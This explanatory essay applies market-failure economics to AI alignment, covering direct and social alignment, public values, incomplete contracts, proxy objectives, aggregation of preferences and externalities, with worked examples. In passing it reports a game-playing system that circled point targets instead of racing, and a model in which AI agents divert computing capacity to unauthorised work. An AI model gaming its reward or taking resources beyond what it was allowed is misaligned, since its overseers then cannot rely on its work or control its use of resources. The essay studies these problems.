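# Commercial Incentives and Socially Misaligned AI: The Market-Failure Case for Building In Public and Cultural Values

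## What it means for an AI system to be socially misaligned

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people want them to pursue. This definition does not specify which people, and a system can do what its operator and users want while working against the interests or values of the wider society. One economic explanation is that the organisations that design and train AI systems earn little from including public, cultural and humanistic knowledge, such as knowledge of history, language, art and ethics, and so supply too little of it.

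*Aligned with Whom* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) uses two hypothetical cases to distinguish an AI system that fails to do what its developer wants from one that does what its developer wants but harms other people. In the first, a developer named Ted builds a program to screen résumés. He wants it to be free of racial bias and leaves race out of the training data, but the program relies on names, addresses and schools that correlate with race and reproduces the bias of past hiring. In the second, a developer named Mark builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network, learns that it is sharply increasing political polarisation, and carries on.

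Korinek and Balwit call a system directly aligned when it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, whatever the effect on others. They call it socially aligned when its goals are consistent with those of society, counting the welfare of everyone it affects. By "operator" they mean whoever creates, runs and controls the system, though these roles are often split between a developer, which designs and trains the system, and an operator in the narrower sense, which deploys it and sets its task.

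The label depends on what the operator wants as well as on what the system does. In Korinek and Balwit's second version of Mark's story, he did not foresee the polarisation and is unhappy about it. The model and the damage are the same, but the case is now a failure of direct alignment because Mark gave the system too narrow a goal. Better engineering could help this Mark, but not the first, who already has the system he wanted. A system can also fail in both ways, as Ted's screener does. The applicants it wrongly rejects never agreed to its use and receive nothing for their loss.

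Economists call a loss of that sort an externality, which is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside a sale and isn't reflected in the price. Korinek and Balwit's examples include harms such as surveillance and the manipulation of consumers, and benefits such as a scientific discovery tool whose value to society far exceeds what its developer earns. Social alignment allows for some externalities. For example, a company that wins customers with a better AI system harms its rivals, but most societies accept that harm as part of competition.

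Korinek and Balwit use an idealised benchmark to explain what "the goals of society" could mean. They assume that society has a complete ranking of all the choices a system might face, and that society itself builds, runs and controls the system. Society would then be the operator, so social alignment would reduce to direct alignment. A perfectly altruistic operator could in theory achieve the same result, but they call an altruist who misreads what society wants a "dictator".

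Neither assumption holds. Private companies run many AI systems, and people disagree. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no fair voting rule is guaranteed to turn their separate rankings into one consistent ranking. Korinek and Balwit therefore settle for a partial ordering, a ranking that leaves some options unranked against each other. For example, nearly everyone may prefer A to B and A to C while disagreeing about B and C. A system is socially misaligned if it picks B or C when A is available, but not if it picks B over C when A is unavailable. A chatbot that gives a voter the wrong polling date contradicts a preference that almost everyone shares. Society may have no settled view on whether the chatbot should encourage the user to vote.

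This definition is workable but narrower than the phrase "social alignment" suggests. Korinek and Balwit do not say how close to unanimous the agreement must be. They also observe that larger groups agree on less, so a system sold worldwide can be judged against fewer shared preferences than one used in a single town. The definition therefore leaves out a good deal of cultural knowledge. For example, many people would disagree about how a model should tell a community's history, even though most would agree that it should not invent that history.

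Other papers draw similar distinctions. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) separates "Task Reliability" from "Social Judiciousness", a standard tied to the broader social good. It argues that the model is not the only thing that needs aligning for Social Judiciousness, because the social relations around it matter too. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that systems that are each aligned can be harmful collectively. If a thousand employers each adopt a hiring screener that suits them, and the screeners share a blind spot, the same applicants may be rejected everywhere, and a developer who checks one product at a time would not see the pattern.

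### The stages of building a model

The market-failure argument depends partly on when each step of AI development happens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science on general-purpose AI, describes six stages, which overlap in practice. Developers first collect and clean data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, they run a model through billions or trillions of examples so that it learns general patterns, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model, for instance by showing it chosen examples or rewarding outputs that human judges prefer. They then combine it with other software, such as a chat interface and content filters, release the finished system, and continue to monitor and update it.

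Design time is the period before release, when developers choose objectives, collect data, train the model, write rules for its behaviour, and test it.

### The argument in three premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. Developers fund what earns revenue.
2. Much of the benefit of public, cultural and humanistic knowledge goes to people who do not pay for it, or is invisible to those who do.
3. Choices made at design time are costly to reverse.

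So, without some correction, developers build in too little of this knowledge when doing so would be easiest. That would be a market failure, a situation where voluntary exchange leaves people worse off than they could feasibly be. Suppose an archive of oral histories would cost a developer $2 million to license and prepare, add $1 million in revenue, and be worth a total of $5 million to everyone it affects, including customers. The developer declines, and society forgoes a net gain of $3 million.

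The first premise is false if taken literally, because companies spend money on things that customers never asked for. Korinek and Balwit point to the codes of ethics and ethics teams that many AI companies have created, partly under the influence of norms among their staff. The argument needs only the weaker claim that expected revenue decides most spending at the margin. This seems to hold even for a company with a declared public purpose. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's document about its Claude models, describes Claude as central to the company's commercial success, and that success as central to the company's mission because it allows Anthropic to do research on the most advanced models. Competition adds pressure because, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, a firm that delays a release for extra testing risks losing market share to a less cautious rival. The observation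 concerns safety, but it is reasonable to extend it to any expense that customers do not notice.

The second premise contains two claims. The first is that some benefits go to people who do not pay for them, which is an externality. The *International AI Safety Report* gives a harmful example, in which someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent. The victim bought nothing, and the harm does not appear in the developer's accounts. According to the report, the incentive to prevent harm is weakest where harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and most cultural harms fit that description. The second claim is that buyers cannot see some benefits, which is an information problem. A hospital choosing a chatbot might gain a lot from one that understands how elderly immigrants describe pain, but have no way of telling which product does. Better tests and labels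 could partly solve the hospital's problem. They would do much less about the externality, since even a perfectly informed customer has little commercial reason to pay for benefits to strangers.

The evidence on the third premise is mixed. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, a rate that would take the largest training runs past $1 billion by 2027. Few developers will repeat pre-training to repair an omission. A small number of models also underlie products in healthcare, finance and education, so a fault in one of them spreads, and fixing it after deployment disrupts the services that rely on it. Advocates for the humanities also consider the matter urgent. The white paper *Doing AI Differently* attributes the cultural shallowness of current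 systems to narrow operational metrics, and the Edinburgh Futures Institute sees "a closing window of opportunity" for the effort to which the paper belongs.

Yet the same *International AI Safety Report* describes how developers update released models without repeating pre-training, by fine-tuning them further and connecting them to outside databases. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples taken from stronger models. A developer can therefore change a rule of behaviour or add a missing fact fairly late. Fluency in a tradition that barely appears in the original data is probably harder to add, and the premise is most plausible in that case.

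High repair costs also give a developer that expects to pay them good reason to avoid the fault in the first place. The third premise therefore supports the conclusion only where the developer does not expect to pay, because the people who lose out are not customers and no court or regulator is likely to make it pay. The *International AI Safety Report* is uncertain whether courts would. Victims can sue under existing law, but harms are difficult to trace to a particular design choice, and responsibility is spread across the developer, the companies that build on the model and the users.

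### Two versions of the failure

The archive example uses welfare economics, which compares the cost of a thing with its worth to everyone it affects. On this version of the argument, the market is at fault because it is inefficient, and the remedy is to include the missing benefits in the developer's calculation. Some omissions are therefore not faults. Leaving out the archive, for example, would be the right decision if it were worth only $1.5 million in total.

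Barry Bozeman, a scholar of public policy, has proposed a different standard. *Public values and public failure in US science policy* (Bozeman and Sarewitz, 2005) defines public values as the rights, standards, social supports and procedural guarantees that a society aspires to provide to all its citizens. Public failure occurs when neither the market nor government provides what those values require. Bozeman and Sarewitz want policy-makers to ask whether an essential public value is going unmet even though the market is efficient. Bozeman's *Public Values and Public Interest* treats the subject at book length.

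The two standards can lead to opposite conclusions. In one of Bozeman and Sarewitz's examples, airline deregulation can reduce service to rural areas. Suppose a daily flight to a remote town costs $20,000 to run, and everyone who benefits from it, including residents who never fly but like having the link, would together pay at most $12,000. Cancelling the flight is efficient, and no externality is left to correct. Bozeman and Sarewitz would still count the cancellation as a public failure if the society holds that all its citizens should have reasonable access to transport, because the town's residents no longer have it.

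The verdicts differ because welfare economics, at least in the form that adds up sums of money, measures worth by what people would pay, which depends partly on what they have. Bozeman and Sarewitz rely more on another case, the AIDS drugs of the period, which earned considerable profits while the vast majority of people with HIV worldwide could not get them. That example is more shocking but less clear-cut, because an economist could reply that a patent holder who charges far more than a pill costs to make is a monopolist, and that monopoly is an ordinary market failure. That objection does not apply to the rural flight.

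Bozeman and Sarewitz conclude that market success and public success should be measured on separate axes. On their grid, the commercial internet does well on both, while American research policy for pharmaceuticals does well in the market but, in many respects, badly by public values. Positions on the grid can change over time. In 1992, the internet served a modest public purpose by linking scientists and had almost no commercial value.

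Applied to AI, an omission can be wrong under the public-value version but acceptable under the welfare version. An example is failing to improve a model that performs badly for a group too small or too poor to cover the cost of improvement. But the public-value version is also vaguer. Bozeman and Sarewitz say that their framework is not a decision-making tool in the way that cost–benefit analysis is, so a developer or a government cannot use it to decide how much to spend. It also requires some agreement on what the values are. For the United States they point to the founding documents, but they accept that public values differ between cultures and periods, which makes the framework hard to apply to a product sold in a hundred countries.

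Neither version shows that government would do better. Bozeman and Sarewitz recall that the US government put billions into a partnership with the three big American carmakers to develop a new generation of vehicles, while Japanese manufacturers, on their own, brought out hybrid cars better than anything the Americans offered.

### Whether the economy has to change first

In both versions, a society could correct the shortfall within a market economy, by subsidy, law or public provision. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) make the much stronger claim that aligning AI with human values "means first aligning our economic system with these values". They work in post-growth economics, which rejects the growth of national income as a goal for wealthy countries and replaces it with human wellbeing, equity and environmental sustainability.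 In their view, the incentives that drive AI development (competition, profit and speed) conflict with safety and ethics, and an economy that is not aligned with human wellbeing is unlikely to produce AI systems that are.

Their remedies go well beyond paying for neglected datasets. They would replace optimising with "satisficing", meeting several minimum thresholds at once without pushing any one objective to an extreme. They would cap resource use, for example by limiting the energy data centres use, and govern AI as a commons. They also suggest converting the leading laboratories into collectively owned not-for-profits.

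O'Neill and colleagues warn that developing very capable AI in a growth-seeking economy would amount to training it to pursue exponential growth, but they do not describe how this would happen, which is the weak point of their argument. A profit-seeking company can sell products that serve other purposes, such as thermometers, and developers train models on particular objectives, such as producing answers that human judges rate highly. Those objectives may well be bad for society, but that has to be shown case by case. The idea that the economy must be replaced first also fits poorly with history. Bozeman and Sarewitz count the introduction of lead-free petrol as a public success. Petrol prices had not reflected the damage that lead did to health, and government made the change compulsory without first replacing the economy. Some of O'Neill and colleagues' own proposals are similarly corrective,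 including Pigouvian taxes, which charge producers for the harm they do to others.

The obvious objection to all of these arguments is that markets also reward serving people well, since a developer whose model misunderstands its users will lose them to one whose model does not. Pinter (2026) formalises this idea in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*. In the model, firms give computing capacity to AI agents, which may divert some of it to unauthorised work. Diversion makes the remaining useful capacity more valuable in production, so prices discourage it. This effect weakens when diversion raises the risk of a loss that everyone shares, because such a loss reduces the return to production by more than it reduces the agent's reward for diverting. Pinter's agents are disobeying the firms that own them, so the model concerns direct alignment, and even there a shared risk weakens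 market discipline. For social alignment, the objection seems to hold for benefits that a paying customer both receives and notices. It hardly applies to Mark's feed, whose users may like it very much.

O'Neill and colleagues answer the reply in two ways. Markets allocate resources by ability to pay, which is highly unequal, and they respond to wants, which advertising shapes and which can differ from what is good for people in the long run. Both points have force, and neither requires abandoning markets. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), for example, argues that the institutions around AI need aligning as well as the models. It proposes intermediaries that would bargain with an AI company on behalf of thousands of users and pay it according to how much it measurably benefited their lives, judged by the users' own values. This would change what a developer earns money for, but it would still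 count only the people who had signed up, and the proposal leaves open how to price benefits that depend on the wellbeing of a whole community.

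## Why values are hard to specify even for a well-meaning developer

A charity with ample funds and no competitors could set out to build an AI system that serves everyone the system affects. It would escape the commercial pressures described so far, but it would still have to turn its good intentions into something a machine can follow. One example is a reward function, a formula that scores outcomes so that the system can learn to produce high-scoring ones. The charity would struggle to fit everything people care about into the formula, and people would disagree about what belonged there.

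### What contracts leave out

Economists and lawyers have long studied agreements that fail to cover everything. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to the contract between an employer and a worker. A complete contract would state what the worker receives for every action in every circumstance, which nobody can write in practice. A promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but neither party means it to hold if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten.

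People leave gaps in contracts because they fail to foresee an event, because another clause would cost more to draft than it seems worth, or because a court could not verify what had happened. Designers of AI systems also overlook things and save effort, and they have some goals that no known technique can teach. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, expecting it to race. The system learned to circle the targets that gave points and never finished the course. The charity could afford to write a longer formula than most companies could, but it still could not foresee every case.

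Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that incomplete human contracts still work because courts, social norms and a shared culture supply the missing terms. They give the example of a robot that has learned to carry boxes across an empty room. If a vase later stands in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward function covers only boxes. A human worker whose contract covers only boxes would walk around the vase, because she would expect to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed if she broke it.

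Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think writing a community's norms into a robot is as hopeless as writing a complete contract. A robot carrying boxes may be right to break a vase if the boxes hold supplies for trauma patients, but wrong if the patients consider the vase sacred and believe that breaking it will hinder their recovery. They would instead build systems that can predict what a community would condemn in the case at hand and weigh that condemnation against the action. On this account, a short instruction works only if the system has cultural knowledge.

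They offer the idea as a conjecture, and language models have since made part of it look easier. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, observe that models trained on human text seem to learn how people use many evaluative words, and can do rudimentary moral reasoning. A current model would very probably know that it should not break the vase. But a model may know what people would condemn without giving it enough weight, and it can only predict the norms of communities it has learned about.

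### What happens to the things left out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes when an incomplete objective does serious harm. In its model, a person cares about several features of the world that compete for a limited resource. The person gives an AI system a proxy objective that includes only some of these features, and the system maximizes that proxy as far as the resource allows.

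Their example is a feed that recommends content. The designer cares about ad revenue (A), engagement quality (B), content diversity (C) and community well-being (D). The feed's true value is A + B + C + D. Users' attention and screen space are limited, a constraint represented in the model as A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100. The designer includes only A and B in the proxy. The table shows these formulas applied to round numbers, assuming that no feature can fall below zero.

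| Stage | A | B | C | D | Proxy (A + B) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Balanced | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Further on | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Up to the balanced stage, the proxy and the true value rise together, so the system would appear to work in early tests. After that, the losses in diversity and well-being outweigh the further gains in revenue and engagement, and the feed ends up worse than it began.

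Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system settles at a final state, every omitted feature is at its lowest possible level. If an omitted feature were above that level, the system could reduce it slightly and use the freed resource to raise the proxy. This need not be a disaster, since in the table the lowest level is zero and the loss is modest.

The main theorem gives two conditions under which the loss can grow without limit. The first concerns trade-offs: changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for any level of value, the set of feasible states that reach it must be closed and bounded.) The second is that at least one omitted feature must be able to fall far enough. Suppose that the first extra point of revenue lowers well-being by one point, the second by two, the third by four, and so on. Ten points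 of revenue then reduce well-being by 1,023 points, and a system that counts only revenue will keep raising it. The condition on trade-offs is necessary as well as sufficient, because without it some incomplete proxies can avoid the loss.

The theorem assumes that nobody intervenes, but real developers revise their objectives. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that each step can be an improvement if the designer regularly updates the proxy to include whichever features matter most at the time. This holds provided that the system wastes nothing and does not change the world faster than people can react. Another remedy is to prevent the system from changing the features the proxy omits, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. Both remedies require the designer to know what the proxy leaves out. For the feed, somebody would have to notice that community well-being was falling, and Zhuang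 and Hadfield-Menell call well-being extremely challenging to measure.

### Adding up what different people want

The model also assumes a single person with a single set of values, but the charity has to serve many people, whose wishes may not combine into a single set. Suppose three residents must decide how an AI guide in the town museum should tell a disputed founding story. It could follow the official record or an older community's oral history, or present both without comment.

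| Resident | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Official | Oral | Both |
| Ben | Oral | Both | Official |
| Chloe | Both | Official | Oral |

Ana and Chloe prefer the official record to the oral history. Ana and Ben prefer the oral history to presenting both. Ben and Chloe prefer presenting both to the official record. Whatever the museum chooses, two of the three residents would rather have something else. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

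A better voting rule will not remove the problem, because of Arrow's theorem. Arrow required a rule to rank X above Y whenever everyone does, and to order X and Y using only how people rank those two. With three or more options, any rule that meets both requirements and always gives a consistent ranking makes one person a dictator.

One escape is to count how strongly people feel. Say that Ana gives the official record 10 points, the oral history 9 and both versions 0. Ben gives the oral history 10, both versions 1 and the official record 0. Chloe gives both versions 10, the official record 1 and the oral history 0. The oral history wins with 19 points against 11 for each of the others. The economist John Harsanyi gave this approach a theoretical basis. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, his theorem assumes that every person, and the AI system too, maximises expected utility, and that people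 share the same beliefs about the world. If the system also prefers X to Y whenever everybody does, its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

The theorem does not supply the weights. If Chloe's scores count double, presenting both versions wins, 21 points to 19. We cannot tell from her choices alone whether she cares twice as much or just uses bigger numbers. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, reasoning that a fair judge should imagine being equally likely to be anyone, but equal weights still require a common scale for everyone's scores.

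Developers make such choices whether or not they intend to. In preference training, people compare pairs of answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, pooling many people's comparisons is equivalent to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points according to its rank. A Borda count always produces a ranking, but it violates Arrow's last condition, because adding a third option can reverse the order of the other two.

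Korinek and Balwit fall back on a partial ordering, which avoids these difficulties by leaving contested comparisons unranked. Rights are a familiar way to express such an ordering. A right to privacy, for example, rules out certain acts and leaves people free to disagree about the rest. Society may also agree on who should decide, for instance by letting companies design their own products within the law.

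Korinek and Balwit accept near-universal agreement in place of unanimity, which settles more questions, but the threshold cannot drop very far. Each comparison in the museum example had two-thirds support, so a two-thirds rule would bring the cycle back. Anyone with a consistent ranking must reject at least one of the three comparisons, so any threshold above two-thirds prevents a three-way cycle. Preventing a cycle among ten options requires a threshold above 90%, and a general-purpose chatbot has far more than ten options. Raising the threshold prevents longer cycles but leaves more pairs of options unranked.

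In *Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Human Values*, aashishreddy interprets work by Mishra as suggesting that social alignment is impossible and that developers should concentrate on specialised systems that serve their own operators. Specialisation makes the task easier. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) attributes part of the success of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, to a narrow target that scientists could readily formalise. But specialisation offers little help with general-purpose assistants, which are already in use worldwide.

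### Whether preferences are the right thing to aim at

The voting rules and the weighted sums take people's preferences as input. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that AI developers should not treat preferences as the target. A preference records which of two options someone ranks higher, but not why. *Full-Stack Alignment* gives the example of a person who puts career before relationships. The choice looks the same whether it comes from ambition or from social pressure, but a system designed to help that person would need to distinguish between the two.

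People also cannot always rank their options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone deciding whether to stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. That person may prefer neither option and still not consider them equal. If the two were exactly equal, adding $100 a year to one of them should decide it, but for many people it would not. A standard reward function gives each option a single number, so it must either rank the two or treat them as equal.

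People's answers also depend on the question. If a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories, most may say yes. The total would measure users' enjoyment but leave out the writers, who might deserve a veto. The system itself can also change people's preferences. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* calls this "performative target shift" and gives the example of people who gradually become more accepting of AI agency because they use AI so much. A system could then match people's values partly by changing them.

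Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing preferences with standards suited to a system's role and negotiated by the people it affects. A good assistant, for example, would admit uncertainty about what its user wants, leave hard choices to the user and refuse to harm others. The researchers note that some preference training already works roughly this way, because the people who compare answers often judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless rather than report what they would personally like.

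*Full-Stack Alignment* proposes "thick models of value", structured descriptions that separate lasting values from passing wants and record how values support one another. When a user asks for help with their health, an assistant with such a model might learn that the user wants vitality and joy, and stop trying to maximise their lifespan. Written rules, which several developers already use, are easier to produce, but *Full-Stack Alignment* argues that plain text leaves the meaning of a value too open to interpretation. It warns that an AI moderator following such rules might ban members of a minority for reclaiming a slur. It acknowledges that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

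Preferences have advantages over these replacements. A developer can collect thousands of comparisons and check whether a model predicts the next one, but has no equally simple test of whether a model represents dignity correctly. Using preferences also leaves the judgment to the people concerned. Some cities use families' rankings to assign school places, and a family does not have to justify its ranking. A thick model has to distinguish values from addictions and fads, and somebody must decide which is which. *Full-Stack Alignment* appeals to what most people would recognise as legitimate. That may work for compulsive scrolling, but it is risky for a minority whose way of life the majority finds strange.

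The museum's problem also applies to negotiated standards, since the residents may not agree on a standard either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people can agree on a few constraints more easily than on a ranking of everything, and that groups can run separate systems where these barely affect outsiders. They concede that disagreement is more dangerous where a system does substantial harm to others, which is where social alignment matters most. Their conclusion is more moderate than their title suggests, since they would keep preferences as evidence of what people value, and this seems right.

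### What researchers mean by "values"

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, checked whether researchers say which version of this contested target they have in mind. The team started from four highly cited papers on alignment and gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They kept the 94 that treated value alignment as a central concern, and two annotators scored each paper on 13 questions.

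Of the papers reviewed, 79% neither defined nor described values, and 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. Only 9% based values on principles. About 91% did not name the group of people whose values the system should follow. One of the exceptions, an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, said its method aligned the model with "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)".

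The selection of papers probably raised some of these figures. All four starting papers concern learning from human preferences or training assistants to be helpful and harmless, so the papers that cite them are likely to rely on preferences too. The scoring was also less consistent than the overall figure suggests. Smart and colleagues put agreement between annotators at around 85%, but the figures they list for individual questions average about 70%. Annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles, 75% on whether it defined values, and 53% on whether its idea of values was "thin" or "thick". The finding about preferences is therefore firmer than the finding about definitions, and both describe research up to 2024.

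Leaving a definition out can be reasonable. For example, someone who invents a better way to learn from feedback can let others decide whose feedback to use. But it becomes a problem if nobody later makes that decision openly, because the product then ends up with the views of whichever raters were available.

Smart and colleagues also quote a critic who blames financial incentives for turning alignment research into disguised product development. None of the review's 13 questions concerns funding, so it cannot show whether commercial work neglects values more than academic work does.

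### Which gaps get filled first

Every developer works with an incomplete specification, and incentives influence which gaps the developer fixes. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on work by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom about jobs that combine several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. If a school pays teachers by test scores, the teachers will spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving. The school may do better to pay a fixed salary, even though it could easily reward the scores. Similarly, a developer may sometimes do better to leave an easily measured goal out of a reward function.

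This problem affects the charity too. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's feed example, ad revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and community well-being is harder still. The charity wouldn't want ad revenue, but it would still be tempted to optimize for whatever it could easily measure.

A company also has a reason to favour goals whose neglect would cost it money. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recall that a Google system for labelling photographs tagged black people as gorillas. The error offended widely shared values, and they think it probably damaged Google's standing with consumers, advertisers, investors and employees, so Google had a commercial reason to respond. They suggest that designers could build such wider consequences into a system's rewards, much as an owner might sell a firm to its manager so that the manager bears the full results of each decision.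 This would help only with harms that eventually cost the company money.

Suppose that a developer has $1 million, enough to repair one of two faults. One irritates customers and will cost the developer $3 million in lost sales, and the other will do $5 million of harm to people who aren't customers. A company guided by revenue would repair the first and a charity would repair the second, but either way one fault would remain.

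LaCroix argues that misalignment is fundamentally a matter of governance. It can arise because the objective is a poor proxy, because people cannot check what the system does, or because the system serves some people at the expense of others. Solving one of these problems does not guarantee solving the others. LaCroix adds that even if everyone accepted a fair procedure for choosing objectives, the resulting proxies could still be poor and the system could still be opaque. The proxy theorem gives some support to the view that misalignment is mainly a technical problem, in which case it would matter little who built the system. The theorem applies to any owner, and better methods of learning what people want would help a company and a charity alike.

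Predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will occur, shows the strengths of both views. LaCroix notes that the software learns from arrest records, which reflect where police have patrolled as well as where crime happens. Its forecasts send officers back to the same districts, where they make more arrests, and the new records seem to confirm the forecasts. Better data may not fix this. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites research showing that the loop can run out of control even when recorded crime accurately reflects the true rate wherever police are present. Engineers might still find a way to correct for the loop, but they have no special authority to decide how much policing a district should receive or whether its residents may refuse the software.

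The governance view is therefore right about who should settle such questions, but whoever settles them must still give the machine a workable objective. LaCroix's framework is less helpful for explaining why developers repair some faults and ignore others. It contrasts "stakeholders", everyone a system affects, with "shareholders", a group that includes companies, regulators and consumers. The market-failure argument has to distinguish companies from their customers, because customers can get some of their complaints answered by taking their money elsewhere.

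Commercial incentives thus help explain which omissions persist, but not why specifications are incomplete. Public institutions have biases too. *Full-Stack Alignment* describes how political pressure keeps schools focused on standardised test scores, until voters and parents debate little else and the wish for creative or well-rounded citizens goes unspoken. A publicly funded developer that answered to ministers might likewise focus on fixing the faults that show up in official statistics.

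## Costs and benefits that fall outside the sale

The oral history archive was an all-or-nothing choice, but a developer usually decides how much to spend on public values. A simple economic model shows how far that amount can fall below what would be best for society.

Let e be the developer's effort on public values, in millions of dollars. Suppose this effort earns the developer 4√e in revenue, so that each extra million adds less than the last, and gives other people benefits worth the same amount. The developer's profit, 4√e − e, is highest at e = 4, where the marginal revenue of 2/√e equals the marginal cost of 1. The net benefit to society includes the benefit to others, so it is 8√e − e, which peaks at e = 16.

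| $ million | Developer's choice (e = 4) | Society's choice (e = 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 8 | 16 |
| Benefit to others | 8 | 16 |
| Cost | 4 | 16 |
| Developer's profit | 4 | 0 |
| Total net benefit | 12 | 16 |

Without intervention, the developer delivers three-quarters of the achievable net benefit. If others gain k times as much as the developer earns, the best choice for society is e = 4(1 + k)², and the loss from leaving the choice to the developer is 4k². An external benefit one-tenth the size of the revenue causes a loss of only $40,000, which could easily be less than a programme to correct it would cost. Intervening is therefore justified only if the external effects are large, and almost every product has small ones.

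The formula also covers work that harms others, such as making a feed harder to stop using. If every dollar of revenue from that work costs other people 50 cents, k is −0.5 and the best level for society is e = 1, a quarter of the level the developer chooses.

A subsidy could close the gap in the original example by paying half of the developer's costs. At e = 16, another $1 million of effort is worth $500,000 to other people, and a payment of that size makes the developer act as if the benefit were its own. The subsidy would cost $8 million and raise the developer's profit from $4 million to $8 million. A charge could produce the same effort. If the developer had to pay $500,000 for every $1 million by which its effort fell short of 16, it would choose e = 16, pay no charge and earn no profit. The total is the same under both schemes, so choosing between them means deciding who should bear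 the cost. Both require an authority that can observe the effort and knows what it is worth to others. Otherwise the developer could relabel ordinary product work as work on public values.

The people who benefit could in principle pay the developer to move from 4 to 16. The move costs the developer $4 million in profit and is worth $8 million to the beneficiaries, so any payment between those amounts would leave both sides better off. But if eight million people each stand to gain a dollar, each would rather let the others pay.

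### Harms to outsiders and goods that rivals can copy

A developer may skip work that would protect outsiders, such as checking that a model does not reveal private details from its training data. It may also decline to produce something useful because other developers would use it without paying. Economists call something a public good when one person's use leaves no less for others and its maker cannot easily keep people from using it.

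Suppose a set of tests for how well models understand Andean farming customs costs $3 million to build. A developer that had the tests to itself could improve its product and earn an extra $5 million. If four rivals copy them, the improvement becomes standard, customers stop paying much more for it, and each of the five developers earns an extra $1 million. No developer that expects this will build the tests alone, although the five together would earn an extra $5 million.

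A charge on harm would not help here, because nobody has caused any. The five developers could share the cost at $600,000 each, or a government or charity could pay. Secrecy would also restore the incentive, but customers of the other four developers would then go without the improvement. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that companies usually limit what they disclose about their training data, partly to protect intellectual property and competitive advantage. Publishing a test also makes it less reliable, because a developer can train a model on the questions, and a high score then proves little.

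*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) recommends that governments treat "ground truth", the reliable records against which people can check an AI system's work, as a public good. It also advises companies to build their own stock of it as a competitive advantage. The two recommendations fit different kinds of data. A hospital has a reason to collect patient records and can keep them to itself, so the likely problem is that it shares too little. With a published collection of folk songs, which is easy to copy, the problem is more likely to be that nobody pays to make it.

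### Losses that work through prices

Some losses to outsiders are not inefficient. Suppose AI cuts the price of translating a document from $100 to $60. A human translator who matches the new price loses $40 and the customer saves $40, so together they are no worse off. Economists call this a pecuniary externality, and Korinek and Balwit put falling wages in the same category. By contrast, when a model reveals someone's medical history, no one else gains what the patient loses.

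Price effects can still matter for social alignment. Korinek and Balwit compare several ways of measuring social welfare. One adds up everyone's consumption, regardless of how it is distributed. Another, named after the philosopher John Rawls, counts only the welfare of the worst-off member of society. By that measure, a system that enriched customers while impoverishing the poorest workers could be unacceptable. Price effects can also be inefficient when other markets are missing, for example when workers cannot insure themselves against the collapse of their trade.

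If a developer had to compensate every worker whose wages it lowered, it would hold back some systems whose gains exceed their losses. This is one reason social alignment allows some externalities.

### Harms that never reach the developer's accounts

Developers do bear some of the harm they cause, through lawsuits, lost sales and bad publicity. Bengio and colleagues point out that this pressure is weakest for harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. If a million people lose $5 each, none has much reason to sue. When a harm is both delayed and hard to trace, the developer has even less reason to prevent it. Suppose a fault will do $10 million of harm in ten years, with a one-in-five chance that someone traces it to the developer and makes it pay. A company that discounts the future at 10% a year values that risk at about $770,000 today, and would spend no more than that on prevention.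 A society that discounts at 3%, and bears the harm whether or not anyone traces it, would spend up to $7.4 million.

A developer can make harm from its system harder to trace by disclosing less, which lowers the amount it can expect to pay for that harm. Bengio and colleagues note that companies do not publish full information about how they manage risks. Harm may also occur outside the country where the developer built the system, which gives the developer's own government less reason to prevent it.

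Some harms are hard for a developer to find even when it looks for them. Bengio and colleagues cite a medical study in which models with strong test scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. They write only that market dynamics "may create" a mismatch between what companies do and what society needs, and they do not estimate its size.

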